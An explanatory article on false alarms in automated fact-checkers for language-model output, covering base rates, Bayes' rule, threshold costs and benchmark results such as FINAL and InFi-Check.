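# False alarms in automated fact-checking: what they cost and why people stop trusting the checker

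## How an automated fact-checker works and the two ways it can be wrong

An automated fact-checker is software that compares a statement with a reference source, such as a document, a database or an answer key, and flags the statement if the source does not support it. Much current work deals with text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write fluently but sometimes include invented or mistaken details. Researchers call these details hallucinations. Checking for them by hand is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about four dollars to check each short machine-written biography against Wikipedia.

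A checker is a program or model that checks claims, and a flag is its verdict that a claim is wrong or unsupported. A checker can be wrong in two ways. Accepting a wrong claim is a missed error, and flagging a correct claim is a false alarm. A false alarm can do harm even though it lets no falsehood through, because a person or another program has to act on the flag, and people who see many false alarms may stop acting on flags.

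### From an answer to a flag

*Check grounding with RAG*, Google Cloud's documentation for a commercial checker, includes a short example. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up documents and giving them to a language model before it answers.) The answer to be checked has two sentences: "Titanic was directed by James Cameron. It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet." The reference source includes a short passage from Simple Wikipedia, which lists Cameron as the director, Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars, and December 19, 1997 as the release date.

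The checker first splits the answer into claims. Google's service treats each sentence as one claim and skips sentences with nothing to check, such as "Here is what I found". Many research systems split sentences into smaller claims. Min and colleagues use "atomic facts", short sentences that each contain one piece of information, because an ordinary sentence is often partly right and partly wrong. Their method splits the second Titanic sentence into two claims, one about Pitt and one about Winslet.

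Splitting a sentence into small claims carries its own risk, because a claim can lose the qualifications that made the sentence correct. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. If a splitter reduces this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", a source that counts the overseas departments will appear to contradict a correct statement. But if the splitter keeps every qualification in one claim, a single wrong year makes the whole claim false. Liu and colleagues attach the year and the exclusion to the core claim as separate labelled parts, so that the checker can mark only the part that is wrong. According to *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a usable claim must be one that evidence can settle, must follow from the original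 sentence, and must make sense when read alone.

The next step is retrieval. A reference source can run to thousands of pages, so the checker searches it for the few passages closest to each claim. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, built a checker for answers about European heart-disease guidelines. It converts claims and passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then compares each claim with the five passages whose numbers are closest. If the line that supports a correct claim is in the sixth-closest passage, the claim will look unsupported. This step is almost trivial for the Titanic answer because the user supplies the passages.

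The checker then compares each claim with what it has retrieved. The sentence about Cameron matches the passage. The sentence about Pitt and Winslet is half right, but Google's rule counts a claim as ungrounded unless all of it follows from the source. The whole sentence therefore fails, and a reader who sees only that result cannot tell which name is wrong.

Checkers also differ in the verdicts they can give. The cardiology system from Masimov and colleagues has three (supported, refuted and unverifiable) and sends only refuted claims on for correction. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which compares language models as checkers, uses two (attributable to the document and not attributable). The second verdict covers both claims the document contradicts and claims not found in it. A two-way checker should therefore flag a claim about something the source never mentions,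 while the cardiology system should leave it unchanged.

Many checkers express the comparison as a number. Google's service returns a support score between 0 and 1 for the whole answer and, on request, for each claim. The developer sets a threshold, 0.6 by default, and the service flags a claim that scores below it by leaving out the citation. In the example, the Cameron sentence gets a citation, the Pitt and Winslet sentence does not, and the whole answer scores 0.54.

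Google's number measures support, so a higher threshold is stricter. It is often easier to think in terms of suspicion, the reverse of support. The checker then flags claims whose suspicion is above the threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. On either scale, a stricter setting catches at least as many wrong claims as a looser one, but it also flags at least as many correct ones.

### The main kinds of checker

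The simplest automated checkers use exact-match rules. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic answer grading, describes programs that extract the final answer from a response, standardize its notation and test whether it matches the answer key. The test may compare characters, allow a numerical tolerance or use algebra. Related programs score how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

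An entailment classifier estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) include one in their comparison of checkers in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. They use it to estimate the probability that an answer follows from the reference, and count the answer as hallucinated if that probability is below one half.

A general-purpose language model can also serve as the judge. The developer supplies the claim, the passages and written instructions, and asks for a verdict. The cardiology checker works this way and returns each verdict with the passage it relied on and a one-line reason. The instructions matter a lot in this design because they determine what counts as an error.

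### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a checker goes through 200 claims, of which 40 are wrong. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Claim is wrong | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | Correct flag: 30 | False alarm: 16 |
| Checker accepts it | Missed error: 10 | Correct acceptance: 144 |

Four rates follow from it:

- The base rate is the share of all checked claims that are wrong: 40 of 200, or 20%.
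- The detection rate is the share of wrong claims that the checker flags: 30 of 40, or 75%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the checker flags: 16 of 160, or 10%.
- Flag precision is the share of flags that point to a real error: 30 of 46, or about 65%.

The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. In this example, the checker flags only 10% of correct claims, yet about 35% of its flags are false, and that share rises as incorrect claims become rarer.

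Flag precision also takes less work to measure than the detection rate or the false-alarm rate, because an auditor needs to read only the flagged claims. Measuring the other two requires checking accepted claims as well, to count the errors the checker missed and the correct claims it accepted. Masimov and colleagues therefore audited every claim their checker refuted on its first pass, and separately asked a physician to judge a sample of accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts.

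Published evaluations often report summary scores. In *Hallucination to Truth*, a review of the field, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) list accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) among the usual measures, and warn that such figures can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Accuracy and F1 also combine both kinds of mistake in one number, so one checker can mostly flag true claims while another with the same score mostly misses false ones.

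The table also requires knowing whether each claim is correct, which is not always possible. Seo and colleagues describe a document with the figure 1000.3 and a claim that gives it as 1000. Whether a flag on that claim is a false alarm depends on how much precision the context requires, and careful people may disagree.

### Supported and true are different standards

A larger ambiguity is whether a "correct" flag marks a claim the source doesn't support or a claim that is false. Suppose the Titanic answer had also given the film's running time as 195 minutes, which is true but not mentioned in the reference passages. Flagging that sentence is correct if the checker's job is to test whether the source supports the answer, but it is a false alarm if the job is to catch false statements.

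*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls agreement with the source "faithfulness" and agreement with world knowledge "factuality". The word "hallucination" covers failures of either, which causes a good deal of confusion. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the reverse of the running-time example. If a passage states that water has a smell, the sentence "water is odorless" is true but unfaithful to the passage.

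Valjakka and colleagues put the distinction formally. Let R be the reference and c any single claim in an answer.

- The support criterion flags the answer if, for at least one c, R does not entail c.
- The truth criterion flags the answer if, for at least one c, R entails that c is false, or c is a specific factual claim (a date, a name, a number) and is untrue.

The criteria give the same verdict on a correct answer with nothing added, a correct answer with a false detail added, and an answer that contradicts the reference. They give different verdicts on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks. This case is common when the reference is short, such as a name or a date, because chatbots reply in full sentences.

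Even under this truth criterion, the checker treats the reference as correct on any matter it covers. "Water is odorless" contradicts the passage, so the checker flags it under both criteria. An outdated or mistaken source can therefore cause the checker to flag true statements under either criterion.

In the cardiology study, Masimov and colleagues sorted their checker's flags on real documents by hand and found that they needed more categories than "real error" and "checker's mistake". Some flagged claims were correct according to another source, and the guidelines didn't contradict them. Others followed a different edition of the guideline from the one in the database. A flag on a claim from an older edition is useful to a doctor who wants current advice, though it would be odd to call the claim a fabrication. In the plain false alarms, the checker misjudged the comparison and flagged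 claims that agree with the guidelines in the database.

Neither standard is right for every task. A summary of a contract should include only what is in the contract, so a true addition from elsewhere is a fault, whereas someone who asks an open question mostly wants to avoid falsehoods. Min and colleagues chose support because they held that truth should be relative to a source the user trusts. They assume in their scoring that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. They picked biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions, but the fit is imperfect. For example, their annotators marked as unsupported a claim that listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, because neither her Wikipedia page nor the film's mentioned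 the other. The claim does lack support, but an omission from an encyclopedia is weak evidence that an actress was not in a film.

### A warning about "false negatives"

Researchers use opposite names for the same mistake. In work on answer grading, "positive" usually means that an answer is correct, so a "false negative" is a correct answer that the checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi use the term this way, with the example of a program that compares characters and treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. *TinyV* (2025), another paper on grading, also uses it this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) does too, and describes an exact-match rule that marked a model's answer of 0.028672 wrong because the answer key gave the same number as 448/15625.

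In research on hallucination detection, a "positive" usually means the checker has flagged an answer as a hallucination. A "false positive" is then a flag on a correct answer, which is how Valjakka and colleagues use the term.

From here on, "false alarm" means a flag on a claim that is correct or supported, and "missed error" means a wrong or unsupported claim that the checker accepts, whatever the original paper called them. In papers on grading, a checker's recall is normally the share of correct answers it accepts, so the false-alarm rate is one minus recall. Papers on hallucination normally use recall for the share of wrong or unsupported claims that the checker flags, which doesn't measure false alarms. Some papers divide the number of rejected correct answers by all the answers tested, including the wrong ones, which gives a smaller figure than the false-alarm rate whenever some of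 the answers were wrong.

### Who receives the flag

What a false alarm costs depends on what happens next, and flags go to quite different places.

A reader may distrust a sentence because it has no citation. The reader may also never see the answer, since Google Cloud suggests that chatbots use the threshold to filter out responses likely to contain invented claims. When such a filter raises a false alarm, it withholds a correct answer.

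A professional reviewer has to check a flagged claim, which takes time even when nothing is wrong. *VERGE* (2026), a system for extracting cancer symptoms from clinical notes, reduces this work by first sending flagged claims to a second program, which tries to resolve them in up to five rounds. Any it can't resolve go to a person.

When a checker is connected to a rewriting program, a flag triggers a rewrite. In the cardiology system, a language model rewrites refuted claims and the checker examines the new versions, for up to three rounds. After a false alarm, the model rewrites a claim that was already correct, which can introduce an error.

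A training process uses the verdict as a reward. In the method that Gupta and Joshi survey, a model produces several answers to a question, the checker gives each a 1 or a 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Seo and colleagues also point out that developers use fact-checkers as a source of rewards. A false alarm scores a correct answer as wrong, and usually nobody can overrule it because training involves far more answers than anyone could read.

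## Why most flags can be false even when the checker is accurate

If 3% of the claims a checker examines are wrong, almost two-thirds of its flags will be false alarms, even if it catches nine errors in ten and flags only one correct claim in twenty. This happens because correct claims far outnumber wrong ones, so flagging even a small share of them produces more flags than catching most of the errors.

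### Overlapping scores and the threshold

Signal detection theory is the standard way to think about false alarms and misses. Radar researchers, who had to tell real signals from noise, did much of the early work, and David Green and John Swets applied the theory to human perception in a 1966 book. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, explain it with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure inside the eye. In their illustration, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. A doctor who diagnoses glaucoma at 30 and above will miss some diseased eyes and alarm some people with healthy ones.

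A fact-checker's suspicion scores for correct and wrong claims overlap. Wrong claims tend to score higher, but a correct claim in unusual wording can score high and a subtle error can score low. No threshold fully separates the two groups, so lowering it catches more errors but also flags more correct claims, and raising it does the reverse. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast-cancer screening. Suppose doctors order further tests whenever the chance of cancer is at least 5%, and this catches 80% of cancers and alarms 20% of healthy women. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might catch 95% of cancers but alarm 50% of healthy women.

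Improving the test itself reduces the overlap, so it can raise the detection rate without raising the false-alarm rate, or lower the false-alarm rate without lowering the detection rate. Changing the threshold can't do either. In one of the studies that Swets and colleagues describe, general radiologists read mammograms first in their usual way and later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. With these aids, they could raise the detection rate from 67% to 80% while keeping the false-alarm rate at 20%, or keep the original detection rate and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%.

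### Counting the flags

Suppose a checker examines 10,000 claims, of which 3% are wrong. Its detection rate is 90% and its false-alarm rate is 5%.

- Of the 300 wrong claims, it flags 270 and misses 30.
- Of the 9,700 correct claims, it flags 485 and accepts 9,215.

The checker flags 755 claims, of which 270 contain a real error, so flag precision is about 36%. It is right much more often when it accepts a claim, since only 30 of the 9,245 accepted claims, or about 0.3%, are wrong.

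The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a flag given an error into the probability of an error given a flag. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

flag precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

If a checker flags 90% of wrong claims and 5% of correct ones, about 95% of its flags are right when half the claims are wrong, 67% when a tenth are wrong, 36% when 3% are wrong and 15% when 1% are wrong. Most flags are false once fewer than about 5.3% of claims are wrong. So if a developer improves the chatbot without changing the checker, a larger share of the checker's flags will be false.

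If a reviewer wants four flags in five to be right, a checker that raises 270 correct flags can raise only about 68 false ones. Across 9,700 correct claims, that is a false-alarm rate of about 0.7%, a seventh of the original rate. Better detection would hardly help, because even if the checker caught all 300 errors, the 485 false alarms would keep precision at 38%.

The two ways to reach 80% precision have very different consequences. As a simplification, the table assumes that the scores of correct and wrong claims form two bell curves of equal width. The separation, called d′ ("d-prime") in signal detection theory, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations.

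| | Separation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 2.9 | 90% | 5% | 270 | 485 | 36% |
| Same checker, higher threshold | 2.9 | 63% | 0.5% | 190 | 48 | 80% |
| Better checker | 3.7 | 90% | 0.7% | 270 | 68 | 80% |

Raising the threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but increases missed errors from 30 to 110. Only a better checker can remove the false alarms and still catch the same errors.

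### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same arithmetic to software that searches a computer system's activity logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

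His main example is an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumes two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so the base rate is 20 in a million, or 0.002%. Even if the software catches every intrusion, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With the same false-alarm rate and a more realistic detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms are real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are real, even with perfect detection.

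Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detection system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and much less by its ability to recognize intrusions. He argued that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect to detect. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that trigger an alarm, so when there are a great many harmless events, even a tiny rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

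He then checked published tests of real detectors against his requirement. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, though a few came close. He called his probabilities subjective, and because he had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, he borrowed from research on power stations, mills and ships. The calculation works for any inputs, though, and text checkers have an easier task than his intrusion detectors because the errors they look for are more common. At a base rate of 3%, which is 1,500 times higher than his, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% can be good enough for a text checker, but it would be far too high for his imaginary site.

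### False alarms add up over a document

People usually read whole documents, and each claim in a document is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a document contains 20 claims, all correct, and the checker has a 5% chance of flagging each one. The chance that it flags none of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the document has about a 64% chance of at least one false flag. With 50 correct claims, that chance rises to 92%.

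Even the better checker, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7% per claim, would put at least one false flag on 13% of documents containing 20 correct claims. To get that down to 5%, the rate would have to be about 0.26%.

These figures assume that false alarms are independent, which is probably too simple. If a checker repeatedly misreads one abbreviation or date format, its false alarms will cluster in the documents that use it. The average is still one false flag per 20 correct claims, but the false flags fall in fewer documents, with several in each.

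Accumulation matters most when one flagged claim is enough to flag the whole text. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a checker that works this way. It divides the source into passages of several sizes, finds the passages that most strongly support and contradict each claim, and subtracts the contradiction score from the support score. If the result for any claim is zero or less, the checker flags the entire response. The rule is meant for audits, where the paper treats a missed error as worse than a false alarm. On a set of dialogue summaries, the checker caught between 82% and 95% of the unfaithful ones, depending on which language model split the text into claims, but only 21% to 22% of its flags were correct. The rule isn't the only cause, because the other methods in the comparison also did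 poorly on those summaries.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

A checker with low flag precision can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on Axelsson's problem, points out that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. The sensible threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Let p be the probability that a particular claim is wrong, C_false the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a missed error. Flagging the claim has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because the flag is a mistake only if the claim is correct. Accepting it has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

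p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to dismiss a false alarm, and a missed error takes an hour to correct later. A miss then takes 20 times as long to deal with as a false alarm, so the checker should flag any claim with more than a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of being wrong. At that cutoff, the reviewer should accept 20 false alarms to catch one more error.

Given these times, the noisy setting does well on the 10,000 claims. The original checker wastes about 24 hours on false alarms and leaves 30 hours of repairs, for a total of 54 hours. Raising its threshold to reach 80% precision cuts the wasted time to a little over two hours but increases the repairs to about 110 hours. With no checker, the 300 errors would take 300 hours to repair. Under the bell-curve assumption, the original threshold is very close to the one the rule gives. A checker can therefore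 be set correctly, given the time that false alarms and repairs take, and still raise more false alarms than real ones.

The rule requires the probability that a claim is wrong, and a checker's raw score may not be that probability. A suspicion score of 0.4 doesn't necessarily mean that 40% of claims with that score are wrong. The probability also depends on the base rate of wrong claims, so a threshold that suits one use may work badly for another.

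Swets and colleagues found this problem in blood tests for HIV. Manufacturers chose the thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people. A false alarm now led to further tests for an uninfected person instead of a discarded pint of blood. The thresholds also stayed the same across groups with very different base rates, from about 30 infections per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. Among company employees, whose base rate was about 0.3%, even someone who tested positive on both the screening and confirmatory tests had only a 13% chance of being infected.

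Chatbot developers face the same question when deciding whether to keep Google's default support threshold of 0.6. If one chatbot makes far fewer errors than another, its claims are less likely to be wrong at the same score, so its developer has reason to flag fewer of them.

The cost rule also ignores how false alarms can change a person's response to flags. The 54-hour total is correct only if the reviewer checks all 755 flags as carefully as the first. If the reviewer starts to skip flags at random after enough false alarms, each skipped false alarm saves three minutes, but each skipped correct flag adds an hour. If the reviewer would still check every flag at the quieter setting, the noisy setting has the higher total once the reviewer checks fewer than about 76% of its flags.

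Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found experimentally that an automated aid prone to false alarms hurt its users' overall performance more than one prone to misses. Designers who use only the cost rule to choose a threshold may therefore set it too low.

### Why test scores conceal the problem

Published scores for fact-checkers often leave the base rate out. One widely used benchmark, LLM-AggreFact, is a collection of human-labelled claims and source documents that *MiniCheck* (2024) assembled from ten datasets. As *Verify with Caution* (2025) explains, it ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, averaged across the datasets. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses the same measure so that its results are comparable with earlier work. The formula amounts to

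balanced accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false-alarm rate)

Ordinary accuracy can rate a checker that does nothing above one that works, which is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy. If 3% of claims are wrong, a checker that never flags anything is 97% accurate, while the checker in the worked example is 94.85% accurate. Balanced accuracy is 50% for the inactive checker and 92.5% for the working one. But balanced accuracy doesn't account for the base rate, so one percentage point of false alarms counts the same as one point of detection. In 10,000 such claims, an extra point of false alarms means 97 more false flags, while an extra point of detection means three more errors caught.

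These three invented checkers have the same balanced accuracy, 92.5%. The last column gives their flag precision when 3% of claims are wrong.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 23% |
| 90% | 5% | 36% |
| 86% | 1% | 73% |

Real checkers show the same effect. *GauntletScore* (2026) tests its full system and single models on RAGTruth, a part of LLM-AggreFact in which about 8% of claims are unsupported. The full system and one of the single models both have a balanced accuracy of about 88%, but the counts imply that about 34% of the full system's flags are right, against 48% for the single model. The full system catches more errors, so it may still be the better choice when missed errors do serious harm, but a buyer can't judge that from the balanced accuracy.

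F1 includes precision, but only the precision measured on the test set. The checker from the worked example has an F1 of 0.92 when half the claims are wrong and 0.51 when 3% are wrong.

Many test sets are split evenly between true and false claims, partly because researchers balance them. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) started from claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. About 90% were false, because professionals mostly investigate false claims, and the researchers balanced the two groups for most years. Balancing makes it harder for a model to score well by always giving the same verdict, but the resulting precision applies only where half the claims are false. For 2024, the researchers found only 30 true claims for a sample of 500, so a program that flagged every claim in that sample would have a precision of 94% and an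 F1 of 0.97.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how misleading such a test can be. Their detector counted sudden price movements in stock-market futures as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of time windows and compared its detections with the official release dates.

- On the dates of US Federal Reserve meetings, every window contained an announcement, and all 126 detections were right.
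- On the first Fridays of the month, 82% of windows contained one, and 9% of detections were false.
- On a broader range of business days, about 10% of windows contained one, and 82% of detections were false.

Averaging the precision from the first two sets would have predicted 95.5% for the third, but the actual precision was 18.3%. Bayes' rule, with the right base rate, predicted 17.7%. The detector's false-alarm rate was about 36% throughout, but the first set contained no empty windows on which it could raise a false alarm. This is one poor detector on one kind of financial data, but Bayes' rule applies to text checkers in the same way.

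The remedy is to report the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that users can apply their own base rate. But many existing test sets are too small and too inaccurately labeled to measure a false-alarm rate as low as 0.7%. One of the datasets in LLM-AggreFact has 501 supported claims, so a rate of 0.7% would mean three or four false alarms, and one more or less would change the result noticeably. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) describes a manual review of cases in which the language model GPT-4 disagreed with the labels in AggreFact, a collection of news summaries that supplies part of LLM-AggreFact. The review found that at least 6% of the samples had the wrong label. When an annotator has marked an unsupported summary as supported, a checker that correctly flags it is counted as raising a false alarm.

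## Benchmark tests of how often checkers flag correct claims

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large language models from 2024 to list the errors in summaries. Between 32% and 41% of the errors the models reported were false alarms. Newer models have since replaced these four, but the study is still useful because the researchers corrected the labels by hand and read 400 of the false alarms to see what had gone wrong.

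### The FINAL benchmark

The FINAL benchmark is built from DeFacto, an existing collection of documents and summaries in which annotators had explained what was wrong with each faulty summary. The researchers drew 1,650 summaries, 1,150 labelled inconsistent with the source and 500 labelled consistent. They turned each explanation into a list of separate errors and dropped 64 summaries that were almost entirely made up.

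The old explanations often left errors out, so a checker that found a missing error would have been marked as raising a false alarm. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had a language model suggest as many more errors as it could, then judged each suggestion themselves. This raised the number of known errors from 1,627 to 2,131. They also removed 181 summaries because they couldn't decide whether a suggested error was real. About 80% of the 1,405 summaries in the final set contain at least one error.

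A model under test reads a document and its summary and describes each error it finds in its own words. GPT-4o then matches these descriptions with a list of errors compiled by people. Descriptions that match count as correct flags, and the rest count as false alarms. When people did the same matching on a sample, 95% of GPT-4o's matches agreed with theirs, and it found 92% of the matches they had made.

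These are the results when the models reasoned step by step before listing errors:

| Model | Detection rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 68% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54% | 59% |

FINAL doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because nobody counts the correct statements that the models pass over.

The researchers also tried first asking each model whether the summary contained any error, and requesting a list only if the answer was yes. Much like a higher threshold, this raised flag precision to 76% for all four models but lowered detection to between 38% and 51%.

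### Five kinds of false alarm

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 100 false alarms from each model into five kinds. Their paper includes a short passage about Apollo 11, in which Neil Armstrong, 38, and Buzz Aldrin, 39, launch from the Kennedy Space Center on July 16, 1969, and land on the Moon four days later. The invented examples below show how each kind of false alarm could arise from that passage.

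- **Overlooked information.** The model flags "Aldrin was 39" as unsupported, although the passage gives his age.
- **Missed deduction.** The model flags "they landed on July 20" because the passage says only "four days later".
- **Omission treated as an error.** The model flags a summary for leaving out the launch site.
- **Over-literal reading.** The model flags "lifted off" because the passage says "launched".
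- **Invented discrepancy.** The model objects to a detail about a third astronaut that appears in neither text.

The models' most common errors were failing to make a deduction and flagging an omission. Missed deductions are understandable, since a summary often states what its source only implies. The flagged omissions surprised the researchers, who had told the models to look only for facts in the summary that the source didn't support. A model may be right that the summary left something out, but every summary has to.

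### A hint that errors are present

Instructions can also increase false alarms. In one experiment, Peisakhovsky and colleagues ran each model only on faulty summaries, with and without a true statement that errors were present. The last column of this table is calculated from the published detection rates and precision.

| Model | Detection rate, without and with the hint | Flag precision, without and with the hint | False flags per 100 real errors, without and with the hint |
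|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51%, 55% | 77%, 70% | 15, 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67%, 67% | 75%, 75% | 22, 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54%, 54% | 72%, 64% | 21, 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 54%, 55% | 65%, 58% | 29, 40 |

With the hint, GPT-4o raised about two more false flags for each extra error it caught. Llama raised about ten, and Gemini raised more false flags without catching any more errors. Only Claude was unaffected. A developer who tells a checker to "find the mistakes in this text" gives it much the same hint, which is false if the text has no mistakes. The experiment didn't test false hints, but they seem likely to do at least as much harm as true ones.

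### The same models on cleaner text

The models' flag precision would be lower on text with fewer errors. When the researchers removed the error-free summaries, GPT-4o's precision rose from 68% to 77% and its detection rate stayed the same. The difference must come from false flags on the error-free summaries. A rough estimate from the published results is that GPT-4o raised about 0.7 false flags per error-free summary, and the other models raised between 0.6 and 0.9.

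If only a tenth of summaries contained errors, with as many errors in each as in FINAL, GPT-4o would raise about 97 correct flags and 620 false ones per 1,000 summaries, a flag precision of about 14%. This estimate relies on rounded figures, and some of the "false" flags may be real errors that the annotators missed. Even so, GPT-4o would be much less useful on such text than its score on FINAL suggests.

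### Checkers tuned to catch more

Some researchers accept more false alarms to miss fewer errors. For *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained two small models, one based on Meta's Llama and one on Alibaba's Qwen, to find an error, name its type and correct it. They had language models write summaries of news and encyclopedia articles, then plant errors in copies of the summaries. A planted error might swap two names, reverse cause and effect, or report a forecast as if it had already happened.

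The test set has 267 summaries with a planted error and 252 without one. In the table, any flag on a faulty summary counts as a detection, even if the model named the wrong type of error. The instructions for the three general-purpose models included one worked example.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| InFi-Checker (Qwen) | 99% | 11.9% |
| InFi-Checker (Llama) | 98% | 10.7% |
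| GPT-4o | 88% | 8.3% |
| o3 | 87% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 84% | 6.0% |

Both trained checkers caught more faulty summaries than o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and flagged fewer correct ones, so the training did more than make them stricter. Compared with GPT-4o, they caught about ten more of every hundred faulty summaries and flagged two to four more of every hundred correct ones. This increase in false alarms looks small, but it is poorly measured because it rests on so few summaries. The Llama version flagged 27 correct summaries, only six more than GPT-4o.

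Bai and colleagues found that many of the false alarms they examined involved acceptable shortening, such as describing a museum's exhibits with one representative example. Flagging such shortening resembles the over-literal reading in FINAL.

Real errors may also be harder to recognize than planted ones. The researchers ran the checkers on FRANK, a set of machine-written news summaries in which people had labelled the errors. Balanced accuracy fell from about 93% to 79–81% for the trained checkers, and from 90% to 77% for GPT-4o. Results are likely to differ again for a chatbot that makes a different mix of errors from the benchmark's.

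HallDetect, a checker from Oukelmoun and colleagues, flags a whole response if a single claim fails. On news summaries, it caught between 96% and 100% of the faulty ones, depending on which language model split the text into claims, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. When its entailment classifier was applied to each summary as a whole, it caught 52% of the faulty ones, and 83% of its flags were correct.

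If half the summaries in that test were faulty, HallDetect flagged between 53% and 72% of the correct ones, while the simpler method flagged 10%. Some false alarms come from the splitting step, which can separate a pronoun from the person it refers to. The resulting claim may seem to contradict the source.

### Whether catching more is worth the false alarms

Both papers defend this trade-off by arguing that a missed error does more harm than a false alarm. Bai and colleagues say this is typical of practical fact-checking, and Oukelmoun and colleagues say it applies to audits, where one false statement may invalidate a whole document. That is plausible, but neither paper measures how much harm either mistake does.

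Bai and colleagues also make the benefit look larger than it is. They report detection rates of 91% and 93% for their checkers and 60% for the best general-purpose model, but they count a detection only when the checker names the right type of error. For a reader who only wants to know that something is wrong, the relevant rates are 98% and 99% for their checkers and 88% for the general-purpose model.

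Under the cost rule, extra false alarms are justified only if a missed error does more harm than all the extra false alarms needed to prevent it. The table gives the number of extra false alarms for each extra faulty summary caught. The first comparison is between InFi-Checker (Llama) and GPT-4o, and the second is between the most precise version of HallDetect and the simpler method. The second comparison again assumes that half the summaries in the original test were faulty.

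| Share of summaries that are faulty | InFi-Checker instead of GPT-4o | HallDetect instead of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2 | 9 |
| 3% | 8 | 31 |
| 1% | 24 | 96 |

If a missed error does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, InFi-Checker is worth using when 3% of summaries are faulty but not when 1% are. HallDetect is worth using at 10% but not at 3%. If a missed error does several hundred times as much harm, as it might in a drug label, both are worth using in every row. The paper's argument therefore holds only for some uses.

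Benchmarks can't measure the consequences of false alarms, because the test ends when the checker gives its verdict. A false alarm that a reviewer dismisses in seconds counts the same as one that leads a program to rewrite a correct sentence.

### Whether models lean towards rejection

Some of these results, including the flags on omissions and GPT-5's performance in the InFi-Check test, suggest that language models reject claims too readily. Bai and colleagues asked each model to check a summary sentence by sentence and label any error by type. GPT-5 labeled only 41% of the correct summaries "No Error", while GPT-4o did so for 85%, when neither had a worked example. Some of GPT-5's other answers may have been badly formatted rather than false alarms. The complexity of the task may also explain the low score, since GPT-5 had the best average score of all the models in the paper on six other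 benchmarks that required only a two-way verdict.

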